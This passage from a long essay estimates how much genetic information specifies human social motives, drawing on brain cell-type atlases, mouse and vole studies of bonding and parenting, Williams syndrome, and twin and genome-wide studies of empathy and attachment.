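| Capacity of the genome | 775 megabytes | Measured number of letters |
| DNA under selection | 54 to 78 megabytes | Inferred from species comparisons and human variation |
| Part that matters to the brain's design | 5 to 39 megabytes | Guessed share of a tenth to a half |
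| Part that matters to social motives | 54 kilobytes to 4 megabytes | Second guessed share, of 1% to 10% |
| New in humans, at one bit per generation | 33 kilobytes | Disputed theory |
| New in humans, single-letter changes under selection | 300 to 440 kilobytes | Measured differences, assumed share |
| Social reward rules as compressed code | 10 kilobytes, or about 60 with six detectors | Byrnes's guess, with assumed line length and detector size |

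Human social motives as a whole therefore plausibly take about 10 kilobytes to 4 megabytes to specify. The low end is about a few pages of text, and the high end is six or seven books. The low end leaves out the detectors, so tens or hundreds of kilobytes seem more likely.

Only genome size and the differences between species have been measured directly, and neither shows which DNA shapes a motive. A better estimate would have to start from the neural circuits behind social motives, including how many types of neuron they use, because each type can have its own wiring rules.

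## What brain cell types and related species show about the cost of a social motive

Neuroscientists have recently counted the types of neuron in whole mouse and human brains. Most of the types are in or near the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places the innate rewards. We can use these counts to estimate how much genetic information a social motive requires from circuits instead of from DNA. Comparisons between related species show how much genetic change it takes to alter an existing motive.

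### Why innate wiring needs distinct cell types

Patel asked Marblestone several times why each reward function would need a different type of cell. In an essay excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Cell types*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault sympathises with Patel, since it seems mysterious that a cell type could represent something as abstract as a reward. The explanation involves how a brain gets its wiring before it has any experience.

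Suppose that one neuron in the hypothalamus should respond to cold by causing shivering, and that its neighbour should respond to isolation by making company rewarding. The two need different inputs and outputs. Their wiring forms before either has been active, so they cannot be distinguished by their activity. A growing fibre can respond to the molecules on their surfaces, but those differ only if the two cells use different genes. If both cells used the same genes, a fibre would connect to either one equally readily, and the genome could not give them different functions.

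Cell types also let the genome direct signals after the wiring is finished. Many neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift past the nearest synapse and affect any cell with the right receptor. Oxytocin and vasopressin, which influence social behaviour, are neuropeptides. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* that about 79% of the cell types in the mouse brain use at least one neuropeptide gene.

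The cortex needs fewer distinct cell types because its neurons can start out alike and take on different functions through learning. A neuron's position can also help determine its connections. In the smell area that Howe and colleagues studied, the front and back send fibres to different targets, and a gradual change in gene activity across an area could be enough to produce such a difference. The number of cell types is therefore only a rough guide to how many connections the genome specifies separately.

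### What the atlases counted

To make a cell atlas, researchers break brain tissue into single cells or cell nuclei and measure which genes are active in each one. Software then groups cells with similar patterns into clusters, which researchers treat as candidate cell types. They then measure gene activity in thin slices of brain to locate each type.

Yao and colleagues began with about 7 million mouse cells and kept the 4 million with the best data. They found 5,322 types, of which 5,205 were neurons. The main groups were:

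| Neurons in the mouse brain | Types |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and smell areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Thalamus (excitatory neurons) | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain: excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum: inhibitory neurons | 1,040 |

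Some types near the front of the hypothalamus appear in two rows. Even so, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain groups have about three quarters of the types. The cortex and related areas have fewer types, but they take up 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major part of the brain.

A second team reached a similar result with different methods. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, sampled 92 places in the brains of 55 mice and found 4,998 cell types. The midbrain was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus and two parts of the hindbrain, the pons and medulla.

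The human brain has the same pattern. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* describes a survey that grouped more than three million nuclei from three donors into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brainstem and hypothalamus had many more types of neuron than the cortex. Another team found the same 24 major cell types in all eight areas of human cortex it sampled, according to The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed*. The areas differed mainly in the proportions of these types, though the primary visual cortex also had some distinct subtypes.

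The exact counts are less reliable than the pattern, because they depend heavily on how finely researchers choose to divide the cells. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes one class of inhibitory neuron in the cortex, for which the number of proposed types has doubled or tripled from one study to the next. The two mouse atlases also differ on familiar groups. Langlieb and colleagues counted 13 types of dopamine neuron and 102 types that release acetylcholine, while Yao and colleagues counted 67 and 48. In people, *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* reports 452 clusters in that region alone, nearly as many as the 461 in the earlier survey of the whole brain, although more than a quarter of its nuclei came from that survey. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their own clusters may not be true types.

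The difference between regions is less likely to be an artifact of the methods. Large neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain often die when researchers separate the cells, so the atlases have probably missed types there. In the human survey, the most varied group of neurons came mainly from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, and the researchers thought they had sampled too few of them. Better data could well widen the contrast with the cortex.

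### Chen and Macosko's scaling argument

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain the pattern with Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems. Both worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues. They argue that the learning subsystem grows by copying a few modules, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network without rewriting its code. The steering subsystem grows by adding new kinds of cell, because each innate reaction has its own inputs, outputs and timing. They express the difference as a power law:

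number of types ≈ *c* × (number of neurons)^*a*

The exponent *a* determines how quickly the number of cell types grows as a region gets more neurons. A region with ten times as many neurons would have only 1.3 times as many types if the exponent were 0.1, and almost 13 times as many if it were 1.1. Chen and Macosko propose an exponent below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem.

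Swallowing is an example of a steering task. A circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while monitoring the animal's breathing so that food does not enter the airway. An animal needs hundreds of such routines at birth or soon after, and few of them can share a circuit. By contrast, the human cortex became twice as large as the chimpanzee's within about six million years, mainly because the cells that produce cortical neurons divided more, a change that needed little new design information. This would help explain how a modest genetic difference could produce a large difference in intelligence.

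The argument about the cortex is convincing. The power law for the steering subsystem needs more evidence, because the plotted data compare regions within the mouse brain. Supporting a claim about how evolution enlarges a brain requires comparing the same regions across many species, from small brains to large ones. The cell types in the steering subsystem may also be less distinctive than Chen and Macosko's word "bespoke" suggests. Yao and colleagues found that neuron types within the hypothalamus, midbrain or hindbrain differed from one another in fewer genes than types within the cortex or thalamus. If many steering subsystem types are small variations on a common design, each one takes less genetic information to specify.

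It is also unclear how many of these cells are involved in social behavior. The swallowing circuit is not. Yao and colleagues link the diversity to feeding, reproduction and metabolism, and only part of reproduction is social. In the human survey, one of the most varied regions was the parabrachial nuclei, a pair of small relays in the pons that handle signals about taste, breathing and body temperature. The researchers found 147 subclusters there from the most varied group of neurons alone. Chen and Macosko list five feelings that scientists have produced in rodents by stimulating particular cells, and only one, the experience of isolation, is social. The others are thirst, air hunger, itch and nausea.

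The cited evidence from people includes a case in which electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus brought on shame. Such cases suggest that the region can help produce a social emotion. But the current may spread to neighbouring areas, and an adult patient has already learned what to be ashamed of, so these cases provide little evidence about what normally triggers the feeling.

Sex differences are another reason not to treat the number of cell types as the number of motives. Male and female mice differ in mating, fighting and their treatment of pups, yet Yao and colleagues found only 26 types that came mostly from one sex, and five that were specific to one sex. The same cell types can apparently produce large differences in innate social behaviour when their connections, hormone levels or activity differ.

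In Asterisk, Marblestone cites the mouse atlas as support for Byrnes's theory. The data fit the theory, and the people who collected them were not trying to test it. But the scaling argument in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* is not independent confirmation, because the paper's acknowledgements credit Byrnes with "the inspiration for the subsystem concept" and thank him for help with the writing. The atlases also fit the view of Cosmides and Tooby, who would expect many specialised circuits. The counts rule out fairly well a brain in which the genome specifies only a few simple drives outside the cortex, but they don't show whether the social part of that specification is large or small.

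### An estimate from wiring rules

Cell types allow a rough calculation of how many bits the wiring might need. Suppose that social motives involve 1,000 types of neuron, about a quarter of those in the mouse's hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain groups. Suppose also that each type connects to 10 others among the 1,000. Picking one type out of 1,000 takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so the whole list of partners takes

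1,000 types × 10 partners × 10 bits = 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes

The calculation doesn't include the number of neurons, because one rule covers every cell of a type. The order of the partners doesn't matter either, and leaving it out reduces the figure to just under 10 kilobytes.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. With 5,000 types and 30 partners each, the list would take about 230 kilobytes. It could also be much shorter if related types share most of their wiring. E. Josie Clowney of the University of Michigan describes such sharing in fruit flies, where more than 8,000 kinds of neuron in the cerebrum follow fewer than 200 "ground plans". One set of genes establishes the plan, and another produces small differences in shape and connections within it.

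At the fly's ratio of 40 types per plan, 1,000 types would share 25 plans. Describing the partners for each plan would take 100 bits, or 2,500 bits in all. Each type would need about 5 bits to specify its plan and 27 bits to replace two of the plan's ten partners. The total is roughly 34,500 bits, a little over 4 kilobytes.

A list of which neurons connect to which can specify a lot of behaviour. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 172,433 neurons using the wiring diagram of one adult fly. The neurons' properties came from an earlier model, nothing was trained, and two fixed rules connected the network to the senses and legs of a simulated body. The fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons were connected, but kept each neuron's number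 of connections and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, the fly reached only 18%.

The simulation also depended on details that a list of partners leaves out. A pathway generally had an effect only if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input, so the number of synapses matters as well as their destination. The researchers had to reduce one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength to make the response to odours as selective as in a real fly. One escape pathway failed until they added an electrical connection that was missing from the wiring diagram. The diagram also came from an adult fly, whose experience may have altered some of the wiring.

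A fuller estimate for the 1,000 types would need several additions:

- The strength of each connection, and whether it excites or inhibits. At 4 bits per connection, this adds 5 kilobytes.
- Instructions that make each type different. Yao and colleagues could distinguish the broader groups of cells well using 534 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. If three of these were enough to define a type, each choice would take about 25 bits, or 3 kilobytes for the set.
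- The internal properties of the cells, such as how quickly they fire and which neuropeptides they detect. Fifty properties at 4 bits each would add 25 kilobytes.

These bring the total to about 45 kilobytes, most of it from the cells' properties. The estimate leaves out changes with age, the detectors for faces and voices if they need other cells, and the rules by which thought assessors learn. Like the estimate from code, it measures the length of the description, not the amount of DNA. The total falls in the range of tens to hundreds of kilobytes that seemed most likely from the genome, but nearly every input is an assumption. The estimate mainly shows that a thousand specialised cell types need not take much genetic information to specify.

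### Circuits for company and for parenting

The best-understood social circuits in the hypothalamus are in mice. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, describes neurons that make isolation unpleasant. Mice that have spent several days alone interact much more than usual when they meet another mouse, much as an animal eats more after a fast. The size of this rebound differed between laboratory strains, so it depends partly on genes.

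The researchers found two groups of neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. One group is active while a mouse is alone, and the other becomes active when it is reunited with other mice. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation neurons, the mice sought more contact. Switching on the reunion neurons made them seek less, as if they had already had enough company. The two groups connect directly to each other and to areas involved in reward and emotion.

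Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a divider still behaved afterwards as though they had been alone. They needed touch, and after isolation they preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one. A genome can connect touch sensors to an innate circuit without solving the grounding problem, so a basic need for company may take less genetic information to specify than many other social motives, including the wish for good standing.

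Parenting depends on other cells nearby. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while virgin females usually look after them, and males start caring for pups around the time their own are due. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) studied preoptic neurons that produce the neuropeptide galanin. When they destroyed many of these cells, females and fathers cared for pups much less. When they activated the cells in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and began grooming them.

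The virgin males therefore had much of the circuit for parental care before they showed any parental behaviour. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, then traced where the galanin neurons send their fibres. Neurons that project to a midbrain area involved in reward increased the effort mice made to reach pups. A second set, projecting to another part of the midbrain, promoted grooming, and a third reduced contact with other adults. The seemingly single parental motive has several parts, and the genome has to specify the output of each.

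Marblestone's essay also mentions a circuit for mating, which David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found in a different set of hypothalamic neurons. These findings are good evidence that the steering subsystem contains cells for particular social motives, but only basic motives such as contact, care of the young and sex. No comparable experiment has located cells for fairness or admiration, and a mouse that grooms a pup may find grooming rewarding without concern for the pup's welfare.

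### Parental care in deer mice

Two closely related North American mouse species differ greatly as parents. Oldfield mice usually stay with one mate, and the fathers build nests, huddle over pups and lick them. Deer mice mate with several partners, and the fathers do much less. The species can interbreed in the laboratory, so researchers can look for the genes behind the difference.

In *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017) had parents of each species raise pups of the other. When those pups grew up and had young, they behaved like their own species rather than their foster parents. The researchers then crossed the two species and bred the hybrids with one another. Each resulting mouse had its own mixture of the two species' DNA, so the researchers could check which stretches went with better care.

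Twelve regions of the genome affected parental behaviour in a study of deer mice and oldfield mice. Eight had different effects in males and females, so evolution could change fathers without changing mothers in the same way. Some regions affected several kinds of care, while others affected only one. A region linked to nest building contains the vasopressin gene, which is more active in the hypothalamus of deer mice than in that of oldfield mice. Giving oldfield mice vasopressin reduced their nest building but not their other care.

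Twelve is probably too low a count, because crosses of this kind easily miss variants with small effects, and one region can contain several variants and hundreds of genes. Even so, a large difference in a social motive did not require redesigning the brain.

Part of the difference in parental behaviour between oldfield mice and deer mice comes from the adrenal gland. *Evolution of a novel adrenal cell type that promotes parental care* (Niepoth, Merritt and colleagues, 2024) describes an adrenal cell type that oldfield mice have and deer mice lack. These cells, which a census of brain cells would not include, produce a hormone that increases parental behaviour, including in deer mice that receive it.

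### Pair bonding in voles

Prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate, while the closely related meadow voles generally do not. Researchers measure the bond by giving a vole a few hours to choose between its partner and a stranger, confined to opposite ends of a cage. A bonded vole spends most of the time huddled with its partner.

For years, receptors seemed to explain why prairie voles form pair bonds and meadow voles generally don't. Prairie voles have many oxytocin and vasopressin receptors in the brain's reward areas, and drugs that block those receptors can prevent bonding. In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species by manipulating the expression of a single gene*, Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to one reward area in male meadow voles, which then preferred a familiar partner, as prairie voles do.

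Later results complicated this account. Some researchers had suggested that a repetitive stretch of DNA beside the vasopressin receptor gene explained which species bond. In 2006, Fink, Excoffier and Heckel looked at many more vole species and found the repeat in promiscuous ones too. *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three lines of prairie voles gene-edited to lack a working oxytocin receptor. Males and females still preferred their partners to strangers, and the mothers gave birth and raised their pups.

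The results from the drug experiments and the gene-edited voles may both be correct. A drug suddenly blocks the receptor in a brain that developed with it, whereas the edited voles lacked the receptor from conception, so other signals may have taken over its role. The drugs may also affect other receptors. Either way, a gene can strongly influence a social motive in one experiment without being necessary for it. It is therefore risky to estimate how much genetic information a motive requires by counting the genes that disrupt it when altered. The count will miss genes that have a backup and include genes that also support many other brain functions.

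### Friendliness in Williams syndrome and dogs

Williams syndrome shows how strongly a single genetic change can affect human sociability. People with the syndrome lack one copy of a stretch of chromosome 7 that is about 1.5 million letters long and contains roughly 25 genes. Many are unusually friendly, and children with the syndrome often approach strangers. By contrast, many children with an extra copy of the same stretch are anxious around strangers or when they are away from their parents.

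These genes affect more than friendliness. People with Williams syndrome also tend to have heart problems, learning difficulties and a great deal of anxiety about things other than people. Their desire to approach people is increased, but other parts of their social life are not improved, and many find it hard to keep friends.

One of the missing genes, *GTF2I*, makes a protein that helps control many other genes. In 2019, Barak and colleagues removed the mouse version from excitatory neurons in the forebrain. The mice became more sociable and had less myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals along nerve fibres. A drug that promotes myelin brought their social behaviour closer to normal. So the gene seems to affect sociability through a process that serves much of the brain, and the gene need not contain any information about people.

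The same part of the genome may have helped make dogs friendly. In *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome underlie stereotypical hypersociability in domestic dogs* (2017), vonHoldt, Shuldiner and colleagues compared dogs with wolves that had grown up around people, and found that the dogs spent more time close to humans. Animals with DNA insertions in and near *GTF2I* and a neighbouring gene tended to be more sociable.

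This evidence is suggestive but much weaker than the evidence from deer mice. The researchers tested the behaviour of fewer than 30 animals and chose the region in advance because of Williams syndrome. Dogs and wolves differ at many other places in the genome, so almost any variant common in dogs will tend to correlate with doglike behaviour. A cross like the one between the two mouse species would better distinguish variants that affect the behaviour from those that only correlate with it.

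### Why a cheap change does not show a cheap design

Some of these changes take very little information to describe. Identifying one letter in a genome of three billion takes about 32 bits, and specifying which of the three other letters replaces it takes about 2 more. If one letter in each of the 12 deer-mouse regions were responsible, the whole difference would take around 400 bits, or 50 bytes. The Williams deletion can be described by its start and end points, which take about 64 bits, or 8 bytes.

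Those figures apply only to someone who already has the rest of the genome. In the notation for description length, with *M* for the old motive, *M*′ for the altered one and *B* for the rest of the brain, they are estimates of

K(*M*′ | *M*, *B*)

whereas the cost of building the original motive is

K(*M* | *B*)

Changing a social motive can take very little information when the brain already has the complex machinery the motive relies on. For example, putting a minus sign in front of Byrnes's simplified formula for compassion and spite would make a friend's suffering rewarding and an enemy's suffering painful. That edit takes a single bit, but it has an effect only because the brain can already recognise people, sort them into friends and enemies, and register what they feel.

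Comparisons between related species are good evidence that selection can quickly strengthen, weaken or redirect a social motive. But they cannot show how much genetic information specifies the older circuits that mammals share, because both species in each comparison have those circuits.

A direct test would add a social motive to an animal whose ancestors never had a similar one, and count what had to be added. The meadow vole experiment comes closest, since one added gene produced a preference that the species normally lacks. But the virus that delivered the gene added a receptor to a brain that already had nearly everything else the preference needed. Meadow voles can already tell one vole from another, and mothers nurse their pups.

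## What twin and gene-association studies can and cannot show

Researchers compare twins, or the DNA of hundreds of thousands of volunteers, because they cannot cross-breed people as they did mice. Both methods estimate how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences. A motive can be innate even if people don't differ in it, yet the results are often cited as evidence that empathy or kindness is innate.

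### How twin studies estimate heritability

Identical twins have essentially the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, and families treat both kinds similarly, the extra resemblance suggests a genetic influence.

The usual method divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. *A* is the genetic share, or heritability. *C* is the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children in the same home alike apart from their genes. *E* is everything else, including separate experiences, chance and measurement error. The expected correlations are:

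identical twins = *A* + *C*

fraternal twins = *A*/2 + *C*

Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result gives:

*A* = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

For example, Fearon, Shmueli-Goetz and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic and environmental influences on adolescent attachment*, studied 551 pairs of British twins aged 15. Interviewers asked the teenagers about their relationships with their parents, and coders rated how coherently they described them, which is the main sign of secure attachment in such interviews. The correlation was 0.42 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, so:

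*A* = 2 × (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44

*C* = 0.42 − 0.44 = −0.02

*E* = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58

A negative share is impossible, so the shared environment's share is taken to be zero. The researchers then fitted a model without the shared environment to all the data and got a heritability of 38%. This means that 38% of the variation in the ratings was associated with genetic differences among these teenagers, not that genes supply 38% of any one teenager's attachment.

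The genetic share can also include effects of experience. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people whose genes incline them to seek thrills. They end up in riskier places and have more accidents, and a standard twin study would count this effect of their surroundings as genetic. It would also count differences that arise because a genetic tendency has a stronger effect in some homes than in others.

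### Why heritability does not measure specification

Suppose the strength of a motive in one person is

strength = *b* + *g* + *e*

where *b* is the strength that a typical human genome produces in a typical upbringing, *g* is the person's departure from it for genetic reasons, and *e* is the departure for all other reasons. If *g* and *e* are independent,

heritability = variance of *g* ÷ (variance of *g* + variance of *e*)

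The typical strength *b* does not affect heritability, because it is the same for everyone. Heritability could therefore be the same whether the genome supplies an elaborate circuit for the motive or almost nothing. If every genome specified the motive identically, *g* and the heritability would both be zero.

Heritability can also change while everyone's DNA stays the same. If *g* and *e* both have a variance of 1, heritability is 50%. If parents start raising their children more similarly and the variance of *e* falls to 0.25, heritability rises to 80%.

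Learned skills such as reading can also be heritable. Turner expects mathematical ability to be heritable too, because genes could affect how well certain brain regions learn, or their initial connections, without specifying a circuit for mathematics.

### Attachment in infants and teenagers

Attachment theory holds that every child inherits the ability to become attached to a caregiver. Runze, Witte and colleagues (2024), in *Heritability of children's Secure Base Script Knowledge in middle childhood*, compare this ability to language, which all children are equipped to acquire but which takes a different form in different homes. Twin studies examine how secure the attachment is, and their results differ greatly by age:

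| Age | Sample | Measure | Genes | Shared environment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 157 pairs | Behaviour during brief separations and reunions | About 0% | 52% | 48% |
| 8 to 11 years | 415 pairs | Stories about a child in distress | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| 15 years | 551 pairs | Interview about parents | 38% | 0% | 62% |

Bokhorst and colleagues published the infant study in 2003. Much of the shared environment's effect on attachment security overlapped with its effect on how sensitively mothers responded to their babies. Two twin studies of preschoolers used other measures and also found little genetic influence.

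Attachment probably shows almost no heritability in babies because nearly all of them inherit much the same capacity for it, while their parents differ in how they respond. Genetic differences may matter more later because older children choose more of their own company and influence how their parents treat them. Heritability doesn't measure how much the genome specifies, so these figures don't mean that it contributes nothing to attachment in babies and a good deal in teenagers.

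The measures also change with age, from a baby's behaviour to a child's stories and a teenager's account of family life, so some of the genetic influence might be on thinking or language. When Runze and colleagues adjusted for verbal IQ, the heritability fell only from 38% to 35%. But their evidence for any genetic influence is weak. When their model included the shared environment, the genetic share was 31%, and removing genetic influence did not make the fit significantly worse.

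None of the three studies measured how much a child wants closeness. A secure child expects comfort from a parent and accepts it, while an insecure child may want closeness just as much but have learned to hide it. Questionnaires about adult relationships measure something slightly closer to this motive. In three twin studies that Fearon and colleagues review, anxiety about whether a partner will be available was 37% to 45% heritable. Discomfort with closeness was 36% heritable in the largest study and showed no heritability in the other two.

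### Empathy and the whole genome

*Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier studies found about a third of the variation in empathy to be heritable. To look for the DNA responsible, Warrier and colleagues ran a genome-wide association study, which tests millions of common genetic variants one at a time for a link with a trait. With so many tests, some variants will appear linked by chance, so researchers accept only very strong statistical evidence.

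The participants, 46,861 customers of the genetics company 23andMe, filled in the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire with a maximum score of 80. Women averaged 50.4 and men 41.9. No single variant passed the threshold for statistical significance. All the common variants together accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, a figure known as SNP heritability. A SNP, or single-nucleotide polymorphism, is a place where people differ by one DNA letter.

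SNP heritability is usually well below the twin estimate. It leaves out most rare variants and any effects that depend on combinations of variants, and the short questionnaires that suit very large samples measure traits less accurately.

The Empathy Quotient also combines understanding other people's feelings with responding to them, so it does not isolate the wish to relieve distress. Its scores correlate only weakly (about 0.10) with a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The genetic variants associated with the scores are not specific to caring about others either. Variants associated with higher scores also tend to be associated with greater extraversion (a genetic correlation of 0.45), a higher risk of anorexia (0.32) and a lower likelihood of autism (−0.27).

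Woodbury-Smith, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide association study of emotional empathy in children*, tested how well 4,780 eight-year-olds recognised emotions and found no variant that passed the threshold for genome-wide significance. Comparisons of relatives do point to genetic influence at an early age. A large study of twins, siblings and cousins, cited in *Genome-wide association studies of infant and toddler temperament*, found heritabilities between 30% and 60% for four traits, including sociability, at 18 and 36 months.

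Much larger samples do reveal individual variants. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) combines 46 groups of participants to study five broad personality traits. Agreeableness, which covers compassion, respectfulness and trust, is the closest of these to social motives. The preprint, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), reports 39 separate variants linked to agreeableness in 611,037 people. Common variants together explained 4.8% of the variation in agreeableness, or 10.5% after accounting for measurement error and differences between the groups. A score that added up each person's variants predicted only about 1% of the variation in new samples.

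Agreeableness had the lowest SNP heritability of the five traits, partly because its genetic links were less consistent from one region or questionnaire to another. Schwaba and colleagues suggest in *Personality Genomics* that culture could be responsible. If genes made some people more sarcastic, and Americans considered sarcasm more disagreeable than the British do, the same variants would correlate differently with agreeableness in the two countries.

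Each variant has a tiny effect. In the preprint's example, a typical variant linked to extraversion would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. The researchers estimate that, on average, about 16,000 independent common variants influence each of the five traits. That number does not measure how much information it takes to specify compassion. A variant can affect agreeableness by slightly changing how neurons grow, how well someone sleeps or how quickly they learn, and even a very simple motive could depend on all of these. The results are consistent with a design that people share, in which thousands of small genetic differences adjust how strongly each motive influences a person.

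These differences may or may not affect the innate rewards themselves. For every trait except agreeableness, the linked variants were concentrated in genes active in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. Byrnes's theory would gain support if the variants for agreeableness were concentrated in genes used by particular social neurons in the hypothalamus.

### Fairness, trust and single genes

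Economic games measure what people do when money is at stake, which may reveal more than their answers to a questionnaire. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In a 2007 study, Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish twins play this game, and estimated that genetic differences explained more than 40% of the variation in which offers people rejected.

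Rejecting a low offer shows a dislike of getting less than the other player, or anger at the person who made the offer, but it does not show that someone would object to getting more. The trust game comes closer to testing this. One player sends money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player, who is now ahead, decides how much to give back. In a 2008 study, Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish and American twins play this game and estimated heritabilities of roughly 10% to 20% for both sending and returning money. But people also return money out of gratitude or habit, and a few decisions in a laboratory are a rough measure of a lasting motive.

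Before very large DNA samples existed, researchers tested a few genes they already suspected. The vole experiments made the receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin obvious candidates. In 2008, Hasse Walum and colleagues linked a version of one vasopressin receptor gene to weaker bonds between Swedish men and their partners. Other researchers linked variants of the oxytocin receptor gene to attachment in infants.

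Fearon and colleagues report that no single-gene link to infant attachment had replicated consistently, and that a study combining two fairly large samples found no reliable links. *Personality Genomics* reports that nearly all the early single-gene findings across personality research failed to replicate, and that large meta-analyses showed most were false positives.

The early samples were far too small. After correcting for the tendency of lucky results to look too large, Warrier and colleagues estimated that even their strongest variants explained at most 0.016% of the variation in empathy scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a variant at the ordinary 5% significance level, a study needs about

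(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.00016 ≈ 49,000 people

At the stricter level that genome-wide studies use, it needs about 250,000. The early studies often had a few hundred.

Oxytocin and vasopressin could still be important in human bonding despite these failures. If their receptors work about equally well in almost everyone, the receptor genes will contribute little to the differences between people, however much everyone depends on them.

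### Miller's argument from heritable values

In October 2022, Geoffrey Miller used heritability to criticise Turner and Pope's shard theory, which assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random. Miller called this a relatively "blank slate" view and thought three kinds of evidence contradicted it:

- A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. Other research found moderate heritability for political, religious and moral values, often with little effect of the shared family environment.
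- If genes only set up a few rewards before birth and upbringing did the rest, heritability should fall with age. But it often rises. For intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood, and one study found a rise in helpful behaviour between the ages of 2 and 7.
- Genetic differences go with differences in structure and connections throughout the cortex, and not just in the deeper areas that produce innate rewards.

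Pope was surprised to be called a blank-slate theorist. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is about how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much of the variation they explain. Turner added that innate rewards can differ between the sexes and change with age. He also thought genes could influence which parts of the cortex acquire more myelin without building in a circuit for recognising dogs or flirting, so he saw no conflict between this influence and learning.

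Byrnes explained why heritability might rise with age if genes set people's rewards. Suppose Alice was born with rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. As a sheltered child she never hears such ideas, so she cannot hold them. By adulthood she has encountered many people and arguments, and has had a chance to adopt the ideas that suit her rewards. Two people with similar rewards would therefore move towards similar values, even if they grew up in different homes. Byrnes says he does not know what kind of reward could make someone receptive to authoritarianism.

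Cannell compared the brain to an AI system with many adjustable settings, such as how heavily curiosity is weighted relative to other rewards. People could inherit different settings and develop very different interests, even though the learning process is the same.

Another commenter pointed out that twin studies usually compare people within one culture. Whatever the culture teaches everyone is part of *b* in the formula above, along with whatever every genome supplies. A small effect of the shared family environment therefore shows that which household someone grows up in makes little difference to a trait, but culture may still contribute a lot to it.

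Turner, Pope and Byrnes have the stronger argument, because we would expect values to be heritable if people learn them from innate rewards that differ slightly from person to person. Miller himself notes that behaviour genetics has always tried to explain variation in a trait, not how the trait develops. But his evidence rules out a cruder theory in which everyone has identical rewards and values differ only because of upbringing.

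The effect of age is weaker evidence than either side suggested. *Personality Genomics* reports that the heritability of personality traits falls with age, and Miller cites a meta-analysis that found small decreases. Under any of these theories, heritability could rise or fall with age, depending on whether the variance of *g* or *e* grows faster. The variance of *g* can grow as people choose surroundings that suit them, but separate jobs, illnesses and friendships also accumulate and increase the variance of *e*.

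### Callous-unemotional traits and psychopathy

Some children show little empathy or remorse and only shallow emotions. Psychologists call these callous-unemotional traits. Psychopathy is an adult condition, but children with these traits are more likely to develop it (Viding and McCrory, 2017, *Understanding the development of psychopathy*).

For *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Essi Viding and her colleagues had teachers rate 3,687 pairs of British twins at the end of their first school year. They selected 459 same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored very high for callous-unemotional traits. If the identical twins of high scorers have an average score closer to the extreme than the fraternal twins do, genes help explain why high scorers differ from other children. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports that the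 heritability of this difference was 67%.

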